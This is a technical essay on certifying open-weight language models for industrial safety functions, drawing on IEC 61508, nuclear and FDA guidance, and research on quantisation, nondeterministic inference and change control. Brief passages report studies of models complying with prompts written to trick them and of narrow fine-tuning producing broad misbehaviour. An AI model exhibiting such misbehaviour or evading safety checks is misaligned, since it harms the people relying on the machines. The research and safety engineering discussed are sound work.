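The builder is the obvious person to write the rules. A model card is a poor substitute for the Linux manual pages, because it describes what a model is generally good at and doesn't define the correct answer to each request. But the builder can derive rules such as "answer 'stop' if the cover is open" from the hazard, without knowing what the developer intended, so there is little risk of copying the model's mistakes into its requirements. This makes requirements easier to write for the model than for Linux, where engineers have to work out what other people meant.

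Testing could also be more thorough than it was for Linux. If each message contains three readings with 100 possible values each, there are a million possible messages. A model that answers one per second would answer them all in less than twelve days. As long as the builder has made its answers repeatable, those results would cover every message it could receive in that format.

But the builder could then store the million answers in a table instead of using the model. A language model is useful when nobody can list all the inputs, such as when reading a worker's handwritten note about a strange noise. Tests can then cover only a sample, so the builder needs another reason to trust the answers to untested inputs.

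For Linux, reading the code supplies part of that reason. An engineer with a model's weights can switch off parts of the network and see what changes, or use the weights to search for small changes in a message that change the model's output from "stop" to "run". The second technique is good at finding faults and works much better with open weights than through a provider's interface. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, can link some internal patterns to recognisable ideas, but it can't yet supply the complete design description that a reviewer would expect for ordinary software. An assessor would probably have to accept more testing and a stronger monitor in place of that description, and might well refuse at SIL 3.

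A monitor for the model's timing would be easy to build. CTRL OS already detects programs that run late and can stop them, and this would work much the same way for a language model. Another simple check could reject any answer other than the three permitted ones.

Neither check would detect the error if the model answered "run" on time and in the correct format while the cover was open. A second copy of the model would make the same mistake, so the monitor needs its own source of information, such as a switch on the cover. The Linux approach transfers well where a simple sensor can show that an answer is dangerous, but badly where only another model could evaluate the answer.

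One advantage the model has over the kernel is that it is easier to guard against. By Pierce's reasoning, an operating system is unusually hard to guard against because everything else depends on it. A model is an application, so another program on the same computer can check its answer before the system acts on it, provided the operating system keeps the two programs separate.

It is also unclear who would take responsibility for the model. The car standard expects a customer and supplier to agree in writing who does which safety work and who provides which evidence. *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project* contrasts this with the kernel's licence, which offers the software "as is" with no warranty. Red Hat takes on that responsibility for its own version. It wrote the safety guidance, was responsible for obtaining the certificate, and employs many people who maintain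 Linux and can repair it.

For Antares 1B, Cisco would be the natural candidate, but it would need IBM's records for the original model. An independent company could also choose one release, keep it unchanged, write a safety manual for a narrow task and collect fault reports from customers. Faults would be harder to fix than they are for Red Hat, because the company would have to retrain the model and validate it again, or block the messages that trigger the fault.

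Somebody would also have to pay for all this. Ahmann finds that open-source projects often publish their code but reserve the safety documents for paying customers or members. A certified open-weight model would probably work the same way, with free weights and a paid safety manual. The manufacturer would then have a supplier to call about a fault, which it would not have with the free download alone.

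## How regulators treat software of unknown pedigree

A regulator can ask for more evidence of safety even if a certificate may satisfy a customer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took part in meetings on an industry guide to assessing software under IEC 61508 (The CASS Association, 2023). According to a footnote in the guide, HSE does not formally endorse it, and HSE inspectors need not accept such an assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe. *Software certification in nuclear I&C components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022) found that the nuclear industry's use of certificates for bought-in components varies between countries and often comes with additional requirements.

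HSE's researchers, the nuclear regulators and the US Food and Drug Administration all want more than a record of use before software takes on a safety role, but they differ on how that record can be used as evidence.

### The research for the Health and Safety Executive

In 2001, HSE published its two studies of SOUP, both written by Adelard, on how engineers could use existing software in safety-related systems and still comply with IEC 61508. CRR 336 covers how to justify using such software, and CRR 337 covers methods for assessing it. Both are research reports by a contractor and do not set rules.

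In their summary of CRR 336, Bishop and colleagues recommend a safety case that grows with the project. The builder of the blade machine would start with the hazards and safety requirements, before choosing any technology, then choose a design and decide which parts could be SOUP. In later stages, the builder would show that the finished parts meet the requirements, that the installation matches the design, and that the machine is safe in daily use.

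The design stage matters most for SOUP because the builder can still decide against using it. Bishop and colleagues include using no SOUP at all among the options if justifying it is too difficult. They also want the builder to count the cost of obtaining safety evidence and keeping it up to date for the life of the system. Those costs could make even a free model expensive to use.

For each possible design, the builder works out how the SOUP could fail dangerously and how to limit the damage. The protections that Bishop and colleagues suggest would all be possible for a model on the blade machine:

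| Protection | Possible use with an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Partitioning | Run the model on a separate computer from the interlock |
| Wrapper that restricts which features are available | Pass on only messages in one fixed format |
| Credibility check | Reject "run" if the sensor readings contradict it |
| Diversity | Compare the answer with that of a conventional program |
| External interlock | Let the cover switch cut the power whatever the model answers |
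| Watchdog | Stop the machine if no answer arrives in time |

The alternative is to show that the SOUP fails too rarely to need such protections. For a language model, adding the protections looks much more achievable than showing this.

Bishop and colleagues also recommend an "evidence profile" for each component, so that a company can reuse the same evidence in later projects. It may contain test results, analysis of the product and its development, field experience, and certificates from trusted third parties. Field experience is therefore one kind of evidence among several, but they had a theoretical reason to value it. If users report faults and developers fix them, the average time between failures should be at least:

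e × t / (N × d)

Here t is the total time in use, N is the number of faults at first release, d is the number of failures each fault causes before someone fixes it, and e is about 2.718. Frequent failures soon reveal the fault behind them, and a fault that almost never causes a failure does little harm. The worst faults are in between and would cause about one failure in all the use so far. The formula assumes every fault is of this kind.

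For software with 50 faults and a million hours of use, the formula gives a minimum of 54,000 hours between failures if developers fix each fault the first time it appears. If each fault causes ten failures before developers fix it, the minimum drops to 5,400 hours. If an upgrade adds ten faults and has been in use for 1,000 hours, the minimum is about 270 hours or less, however long the old version ran. Bishop and colleagues conclude that software whose developers keep adding functions may never become more reliable overall.

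Pierce used this theory to estimate the reliability of Linux, but it is of little use for an open-weight model, because the improvement in reliability comes from repairs and nobody repairs a fixed set of weights. A message that produces a wrong answer this year will still produce it in ten years. The builder can block that message, but other builders have to hear about the problem and block it too. If the developer retrains the model instead, the new version has an unknown number of new faults. A builder who keeps the original weights has to use the basic calculation from failure-free hours.

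Field experience was a small part of the evidence for DUST-EXPERT, the program that advises on explosive dusts. Its developers had to justify six properties at SIL 2, including accuracy, security and ease of use. Field data supported only one of them, functional correctness, and only for the run-time system beneath the program. The developers also supported that property with analysis, desk checks and two kinds of testing. One kind, statistical testing, was meant to show that the program gave a dangerous result in no more than 1 in 1,000 consultations.

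Field history was supporting evidence at SIL 2. Bishop and colleagues think that tests and field experience will often be adequate without examining the software's internals. At higher levels, they expect that assessors may consider other evidence essential, such as source code analysis.

### The nuclear regulator's two-part case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is more demanding. Its inspectors use the guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is due for a major review in December 2026. Unless a plant operator can justify a better figure, ONR generally lets the operator claim only that a computer-based system will fail in no more than about 3 out of 10 demands, a failure rate too high even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

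To claim more, the operator needs a case with two parts. The first, which ONR calls "production excellence", covers everything from the original specification to the installed system. The operator has to show that the developers followed accepted standards, managed quality and tested every function. The second is "independent confidence building", in which people independent of the supplier examine and test the final product, preferably with methods that differ from the supplier's. Strong evidence for one part can reduce what ONR expects for the other, but both have to be sound.

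ONR puts systems into three classes, with class 1 the most important for safety. The table gives the usual and best claims for each class.

| Class | Development techniques ONR initially expects | Usual claim | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR highly recommends statistical testing to support these figures. The tests have to reflect real demands, and each must start with the system in the same state, which suits a model that begins every request with an empty conversation. But passing the tests is not enough, because ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on how people designed and checked it, with statistics in support.

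An open-weight model is weakest on production because its development records are missing. ONR lists data on prior use among the methods for independent confidence building, so a good record of use would strengthen the part of the case where the model is already fairly strong.

An operator can compensate for weaknesses in how software was developed, but each remedy has to address a specific weakness. If a supplier has no formal staff development programme, for example, ONR says a review of the engineers' CVs and qualifications might be enough. More serious gaps may require the manufacturer to do work such as improving its design documents. For Antares 1B, the operator could have to ask Cisco and IBM to reconstruct training records for a single customer.

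If the independent checks find many faults, ONR requires the operator to do more than correct them. The operator must also re-examine the production process for similar errors, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. Independent testers would probably find many wrong answers in a general-purpose language model, and the operator would have no production process of its own to re-examine.

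ONR gives field history far more weight for microprocessors. They are too complex for simple analysis, so ONR wants only proven ones in safety systems. An operator can prove a microprocessor's suitability with either many installation-years free of design faults or a rigorous formal proof of the design. A chip's maker normally publishes exactly what each instruction should do, so users can recognise a design fault when they see one. An AI developer might ask to use field history in the same way, but most of a language model's possible requests have no such definition of a correct answer.

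### Smart devices from makers who disclose little

Nuclear operators already have a similar problem with "smart" devices, which are instruments such as pressure sensors and valve controllers with a small computer inside. Conventional versions are disappearing from the market. Smart-device makers usually regard their software as a trade secret, and nuclear plants buy too few devices to have much influence over these companies.

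ONR tries to allow for this without abandoning the two-part case. The operator compares the maker's development process with IEC 61508, deals with any gaps and then selects independent checks suited to the device's class. ONR's example for class 3 has six basic measures:

- tests of the device type
- commissioning tests
- records of inspection and maintenance
- data on prior use from reputable sources
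- evidence of the manufacturer's pedigree
- analysis of how the hardware could fail

The same six appear in the examples for class 2 and class 1. For class 2, ONR adds source-code analysis and an independent certificate backed by evidence. For class 1, it also adds statistical testing, an independent safety assessment and a review of the software tools. Prior use is therefore supporting evidence in every class, and the higher classes require more evidence of other kinds.

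A class 3 device may be acceptable without the operator seeing its source code, if a broad range of other checks compensates. When the reliability claim is no stronger than 1 failure in 10 demands, ONR also accepts that published information from an accredited independent test house may be enough for the production part. The operator still has to check that the test house's methods and findings suit the intended use. This is probably the most promising route in ONR's guide for an open-weight model, because a test house could assess one fixed release for a narrow task and sell the report to many operators.

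ONR defines smart devices as having limited functions that the user cannot modify or add to, which rules out a downloaded language model that its user can retrain. If a manufacturer built the same weights into a sealed vibration sensor that reports only "normal" or "abnormal", the buyer could treat the sensor as a smart device, but the assessor would still have to evaluate a very complex program.

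The nuclear industry has dealt with some of that complexity before. It analysed one smart sensor that had 16,000 lines of code for its actual job and another 100,000 for communicating with other equipment. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, gives this example. Eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR, agreed the document.

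The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also warns that a supplier might replace a conventional device with a smart one without the customer noticing. Operators therefore have to set up their purchasing to detect such changes. They would be wise to watch for language models in the same way.

### The regulators' common position on field history

The task force's document mainly covers systems of the highest safety importance. The task force members agree that earlier assessments and documented operating experience are helpful but not sufficient for existing software. They don't think operating experience alone can justify even a less critical safety-related system, but they accept that a long, faultless and well-documented record in several installations can provide substantial supporting evidence.

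The task force treats that record of past use as a kind of test result. An operator can ask for the same sort of credit for the record as for factory or site tests, but the record does not count as evidence that the software is well designed. This seems sensible, because ten million hours of use may show that a program seldom fails without showing why it is reliable or what would make it fail.

Even this limited credit has strict conditions, much like those of Route 2S in IEC 61508. The functions and inputs must match the earlier use. The version must also match, unless an analysis shows that later changes did not affect the relevant parts. The operator must also provide evidence that the record omits no safety-relevant fault. Experience from outside safety applications generally earns no credit unless it meets very stringent conditions. This restriction excludes nearly all current use of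 open-weight models.

The task force recommends collecting a lot of detail:

- the configuration and functions in use, the types of input signal and the number of systems
- the number and types of demands, and the time since the last release and the last severe error
- a description of each error, its date, its severity and how the developers fixed it
- the faults corrected in each release and any problems still outstanding

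Past use counts somewhat more for smart devices. When design information is missing, the task force allows operators to compensate with other evidence, including operating experience. That experience should come from sources such as product returns and failure notices. An open-weight developer receives no returned products, so a company that sells devices containing the model would have to gather this evidence.

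The reliability an operator wants to claim determines how much of the software it needs to see. If the claim allows more than 1 failure in 100 demands, the operator may not need the source code. At 1 in 100, the task force expects the operator to obtain and analyse the code. If the maker refuses to provide it, the operator can use statistical testing instead, after showing that it tried to get the code and that no suitable alternative device exists. At 1 in 1,000, the task force expects full analysis of the source code.

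An operator of an open-weight model doesn't have to persuade a reluctant supplier to share the weights. But engineers can't analyse weights as they would source code, so having them doesn't satisfy the requirement for source-code analysis.

The common position is not law, and national rules may differ from it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes part in the task force's meetings but is not a member. *An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla and Carte, 2026) republished the 2022 revision as a technical reference for NRC staff, who may draw on it when revising US guidance.

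A document review for ONR looked at how fields such as aviation, medicine and defence give credit for software reliability. It found that high-risk industries outside the nuclear sector typically use methods no more advanced than the nuclear sector's, and that only the space industry takes a comparably advanced approach to probabilities.

### Off-the-shelf software in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had guidance on off-the-shelf software in medical devices since 1999 and last revised it in 2023. The guidance covers generally available software whose life cycle the device maker cannot fully control, which fairly describes an open-weight model. The maker remains responsible for the safety of the finished device.

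A device maker has to tell the FDA exactly which software and version it uses, what the software does in the device, how the maker knows it works, and how the maker will keep track of it afterwards. The maker also assesses the risks if the software fails. To show that the software works, the maker relies mainly on testing for that device, along with what it knows about existing bugs. The FDA does not set a number of hours of prior use that can replace this testing. Field history can therefore help the maker choose software and list its known problems, but it is not a separate route to approval. IEC 62304 treats software of unknown pedigree (SOUP) in much the same way.

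If a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the device maker also has to provide assurance about the original developer's methods, and the FDA recommends an audit of that developer. If no audit is possible and a serious risk remains despite the safeguards, the software may not be appropriate for the device. A developer that gives its weights away has little reason to let a device maker audit it. For a high-risk device, the lack of an audit could be a bigger obstacle than too few operating hours.

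### What nuclear regulators say about AI

The 2026 common position also applies to AI, since the task force states that its existing positions remain applicable to new technologies the nuclear industry is considering, including machine learning. The rules on existing software would therefore be the natural ones to apply to a downloaded model.

The task force also defines software to include all data that determines how a system carries out its calculations, which clearly covers a model's weights. In a system of the highest importance, the weights would need the same analysis and review as newly written software, with reverse engineering if necessary to work out the full specification. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so no record of use would qualify one for a reactor's main protection system under these rules.

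The British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators had taken a similar position two years earlier. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), has a chapter on applying existing safety and security engineering principles to AI. ONR's announcement of the paper, *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), lists rapid improvement through retraining on new information and experience as a possible benefit of AI. Such retraining conflicts with building up a long record of use for a single version.

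Less critical uses look more promising. ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an AI project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency saw significant potential for AI in real-time monitoring of nuclear operations. They also found that technical justification remains a challenge, and that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough where the safety consequences are higher.

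Monitoring could also build a useful record. Bishop and colleagues advise organisations to introduce new SOUP in low-integrity applications first, because satisfactory operation there strengthens the case for the next use. A plant could run a fixed version of an open-weight model alongside its existing vibration alarms for several years, logging every reading and answer but not letting the model act. If the operator later wanted to use the model in a class 3 system with the same sensors, it would have a record of the same version doing the same job. ONR would still ask how the developer had produced the model.

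## Whether every copy of a model is the same item

A power plant that logs a model's answers for several years has a record of one version doing one job. Other plants can add their operating hours to that record only if their copies count as the same item, and matching checksums for the weights are not enough to establish that.

A model's answers also depend on the numerical precision, the software and chip that run the model, how many requests it handles at once, and the settings for choosing each word. The system prompt (standing instructions placed before every request) matters too, as do any documents or tools the model uses and any later fine-tuning. Researchers have measured most of these effects.

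### Rounded copies

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. To fit a model on a smaller chip, people round the weights to 8 or 4 bits each, which engineers call quantisation. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals. One test measured how often a model continued a compliant reply to a harmful request when given the first few words of that reply. The original Qwen2.5-3B did so 18.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 24.2%. Another test used prompts written to trick a model into complying. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%, but the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either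 test.

The number of bits did not predict these changes. A different 4-bit format, from the program llama.cpp, shifted neither Qwen2.5-3B nor Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya concludes that engineers have to compare each rounded copy with its original.

Depending on the model, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's exactly, and the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a failure rate measured on the original might roughly hold for an 8-bit copy, even though a list of the messages the original gets wrong would not. Even the rate is uncertain, because Kaya treated two versions as equivalent if they differed by less than five percentage points, and a function that may fail once in 100 demands is allowed a failure rate of only 1%.

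Other results are mixed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), by the developers of a Swiss open model, reports that 8-bit copies lose almost nothing, but that one 4-bit format makes part of the 8-billion-parameter version produce invalid numbers. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six that providers labelled as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored lower than the full-precision copies on two maths tests, by 5.5 and 9 points. Other differences between providers could explain some of that gap. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that rounding left refusals intact but increased bias in open-ended answers.

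### Why the same file can give different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same message even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should prevent this because the model always picks the most likely next token. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in a common 16-bit format, where adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 produces about 1.008 in one order and exactly 1 in another. When two tokens are almost equally likely, an error this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

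Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the computer processes together). One reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation was about 2 points. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on that test.

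Batch size is the main reason that a hosted model can answer the same message differently from one minute to the next. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which traced the problem to batch sizes that vary with how busy the servers are. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the random choice between tokens, not the arithmetic behind it (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

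A machine builder can avoid most of this by running the model on site and sending it one request at a time. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gave bit-identical results as long as it ran with the same chip model, software versions, precision format, batch size and division of work among chips. Results also matched exactly between chips of the same model rented from two companies.

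This is the best evidence that a thousand machines can all run the same item. Cankaya tested data-centre chips, so a builder using a small industrial chip would have to repeat the experiment. The one exception was some models with weights rounded to whole numbers, for which a software routine added numbers in an unpredictable order. Switching to another routine solved the problem for one such model.

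Software updates are harder to judge, because a builder can't tell from the version number alone whether an update matters. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its chips, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip Cankaya tested. The builder therefore has to rerun the comparison after each update.

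Hosting companies need large batches, so two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have special modes for repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the fix is to replace the routines that add numbers in an order that depends on the batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs in *Vosti*. vLLM's mode passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B it had mismatches in every category, including all 90 comparisons in which the software split a long prompt into different pieces.

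Qin and colleagues built Vosti, whose outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and stored results cannot change the output if the chip routines behave as specified. They point out that a system can be perfectly repeatable and still compute the wrong result.

Making a model's answers repeatable slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose output fell by 56% when a single request needed a repeatable answer, because that request forced the whole batch onto slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more output than such routines allow, by controlling the size and shape of each batch instead. Either slowdown would hardly affect a factory machine that queries its model once a second.

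Numerical changes mostly affect close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability varied between chips and batch sizes mainly when it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model that makes decisions instead of writing text, where most of the decisions that changed after rounding had a small margin beforehand. A simple formula predicted the share of changed decisions to within 1.3 percentage points at every precision tested.

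Only 4% of decisions had small margins on the kinds of task the model was made for, compared with 59% on public test sets. A builder of the blade machine could measure the margin between "run" and "stop" for each message and make the machine stop whenever the margin is small. Small numerical differences between copies would then matter much less.

### Prompts, settings and other additions

Hosted copies of an open-weight model can differ even when they share its name. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 hosted copies of 13 open models by asking simple questions such as "Name a sound" and comparing the one-word answers with each model's usual ones. Ninety-two copies matched the model they were listed as. One copy sold as Llama 4 Maverick was actually Gemma 4.

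In a stricter test, 22 of the 96 copies, including the four mismatches, answered differently from other providers' copies of the same model. One cause was the setting that makes a model reason before it answers. Of 15 hosted copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned almost every time, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests.

Hidden text is another likely cause. For 19 copies, the provider charged for more input than other providers did for the same message, which suggests that it had added instructions or used a different template. When Parikh added even a harmless instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", the method's success at identifying models fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

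*DiFR* (2025) found that the output of five public copies of Llama 3.1 8B differed from a reference copy by widely varying amounts, even at temperature zero. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some providers may serve lower-precision copies without saying so, and mentions a model that needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. A log of failure-free hours that records only a model's name is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

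Some changes happen even when nobody edits the software. Llama's standard template inserts a date into the prompt, and Kaya had to hold that date constant to make the runs comparable. A machine that used the unmodified template would send its model a slightly different prompt every day.

Documents and tools need the same care because their text becomes part of the model's input. A model that consults a repair manual may answer differently after someone updates the manual. The builder can prevent this by freezing the manual, but can't freeze a live search engine.

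### Fine-tuning and impact analysis

Engineers routinely change conventional safety software without starting again by doing an impact analysis, which traces a change to everything it could affect. If an engineer edits the function that reads the blade machine's cover switch, other engineers can list the parts of the program that use it, retest them and explain why the rest should behave as before. Moore describes how Codethink partly automates this for its Linux system. When someone changes a component, the software marks the requirements that depend on it as invalid until a person reviews them.

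In most language models, a large share of the weights contributes to every answer, and retraining adjusts many of them at once. As a result, an engineer who can see exactly which weights changed still can't see which answers will change.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect financial advice. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour on unrelated subjects and measured how far each model had moved from its original behaviour towards the worst possible score.

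| Model | Average shift towards the worst possible score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.1% |

Part of Ministral's result may reflect a loss of ability, since the model also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method did not reach some parts of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other AI models as judges, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the differences between models are too large for an engineer to assume that one model will react like another.

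A short test can miss damage caused by training. Training on insecure code produced no bad answers to the eight questions researchers in this field usually ask, yet discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. An impact analysis based on those questions would have shown no change.

The comparison is weaker because a machine builder would not train a model on deliberately bad examples. When Domingues and colleagues used good answers to the same prompts instead, the shift was close to zero. However, Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

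Interpretability research may eventually help engineers predict the effect of retraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that bad training in four unrelated subjects acted through the same small set of internal patterns, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Applying the same block to the weight updates made no difference. Engineers may therefore learn more from what happens inside the running model than from a list of changed weights. The result is promising, but it concerns one type of misbehaviour and is far from a method that an assessor could apply to a cover switch.

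For now, a builder should correct faults outside the weights where possible. A filter that blocks one message affects only that message. If fine-tuning is unavoidable, the builder could store the changes as a separate add-on and use it only for one type of message. The original weights would handle the others, so their record would remain intact.

### Change control in practice

Certifiers and regulators have found ways to approve products that keep changing. Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* explains why such methods are needed. A conventional certificate covers one software configuration on specific hardware. Certifying a complex car operating system can take three to five years, and recertifying a small change can take most of another year. Red Hat wants certification to become part of the normal update process, although it says this may require changes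 to how certifiers apply ISO 26262.

Codethink's arrangement with Exida goes further because it covers modified versions of CTRL OS. Exida assessed the modification procedure, so versions that follow it need no reassessment, and Exida checks them later at surveillance audits. Moore's report is an assessment of a process, so it gives no hardware or software version numbers. Assessing the process makes sense for an organisation that controls its product and can trace each change.

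The FDA's predetermined change control plan is the best-developed scheme for AI. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* adds that the manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria in advance.

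Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, is an example. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's manufacturer. The plan required the second version to meet the original accuracy targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first.

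Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data, and they agreed on 290. The reported accuracy figures imply that the new version was correct on eight of the other ten. The new version passed, and the first version remains as a fallback for patients without a lung capacity measurement.

This is a sensible way to update a diagnostic aid, and a machine builder could copy most of it. The margin would have to be much smaller, because 10 percentage points is the entire failure allowance of an on-demand SIL 1 function. The builder could describe its own fine-tuning in advance, but it would struggle to do the same for the developer's next release because it does not know what will change.

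The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, but manufacturers generally lock the model once a device is authorised.

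All of these schemes rely on tests that engineers repeat after each change, and none transfers a record of use from one version to the next. For a function that acts on demand, repeated testing may be the better approach, because a builder who can run thousands of realistic simulated demands within hours of every update has little reason to wait years for field history.

### Who would run the process

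Codethink, Red Hat and Fibresolve's manufacturer each control their own product. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model once other people start altering it. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025. Many are altered versions of other models, and the original publisher may not know they exist. Özcan and colleagues also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release a model openly, let alone for maintaining it afterwards.

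Apertus comes closer than most because its developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights, and they collect findings from outside engineers who run the model. They learned about the faulty 4-bit format this way. But collecting reports is voluntary, and it doesn't oblige the developers to warn every user or to keep an old version working.

The owner would realistically be the company that sells the machine or an independent company that supports one release. Either could ignore the thousands of derivatives and refuse every version it has not tested. Manufacturers that want to pool their operating hours would have to accept the same owner's decisions about updates, which may be harder than agreeing on which model to use.

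### How long a model stays in use

Popular models change quickly, but older versions can stay in use for a year or more. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to hosted models in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which were about a year old, together received more requests than any other model family in the sample. Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, was still in use despite several newer Qwen models.

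Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep an older model because they have already tested it and adapted their prompts to it. Some models remain available even longer. Parikh's tests in 2026 included a hosted copy of Mistral Nemo, which came out in July 2024.

A year or two of wide use is long enough to support a modest claim but too short for a stricter one. A thousand machines could support a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours after four months, but a limit of one per ten million hours would take them 3.4 years. The builder also has to design and test the machine before the count starts. By the time the record could support the stricter limit, most other users would probably have stopped using the model.

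That matters less for weights stored on site, which keep working after a model stops being popular. The software that runs them changes faster. Cankaya's paper of June 2026 used version 0.11.2 of vLLM, and the paper by Qin and colleagues three months later used 0.28.0. A builder who stays on one version of vLLM also misses later security fixes, so the computer running the model should be isolated from the internet.

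Chips go out of production as well. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduced the calculations of several NVIDIA chips for parts of one small model. Investigators could use a similar program to replay an old failure after the original chips are gone. It would be too slow to run the machine, so the builder would still need to buy spare chips at the start.

### What a frozen configuration would contain

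A record of use could attach to a configuration like this one:

| Part | What the builder fixes and records |
|---|---|
| Weights | Checksum of the exact file in use, after any rounding |
| Fine-tuning | None after the count starts, and a separate checksum for any add-on |
| Precision | Number format of the weights and of the arithmetic |
| Inference software | Version of every program, library and driver, with automatic updates off |
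| Hardware | Chip model, number of chips and how they share the work |
| Batching | One request at a time, with no reuse of results stored from earlier requests |
| Sampling | Temperature zero or a recorded random seed, the reasoning setting and the maximum length of an answer |
| System prompt and template | Exact text, including any date that the template inserts |
| Retrieval data | A fixed copy of the documents, or none |
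| Tools | Version and settings of each tool, or none |

The builder should also store a few hundred test messages with the exact numerical results from a reference machine. Every machine could run them at start-up and stay out of service if a single bit differed. A technician who installed the wrong driver would then find out before the machine added any hours to the record.

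## Whether past use resembles new use and failures were recorded

A machine builder who freezes every part of a configuration can show that a thousand machines run the same model. Before the machines' operating hours count as proven-in-use evidence, an assessor also has to know that the earlier use resembled the new use and that someone recorded the failures. Most people who use open-weight models today use them for something very different from running a machine, and hardly anyone records the models' mistakes.

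### What people use open-weight models for

Some of the best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. In mid-2025, about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and games, and 15% to 20% were for programming. Translation, general questions and education had smaller shares. For Chinese open-weight models, roleplay made up about 33%, and programming and technology together made up 39%. Industrial control does not appear among the main categories.

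The requests are also very different from those a machine would send. The average prompt on OpenRouter, across open and closed models, had grown to about 6,000 tokens by late 2025, while a message with three sensor readings might take 30.

Use also changes quickly. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens on the service in early 2025 to more than half by November. A log from the start of that year would have poorly represented the requests the service handled by the end of it, let alone those a factory would send.

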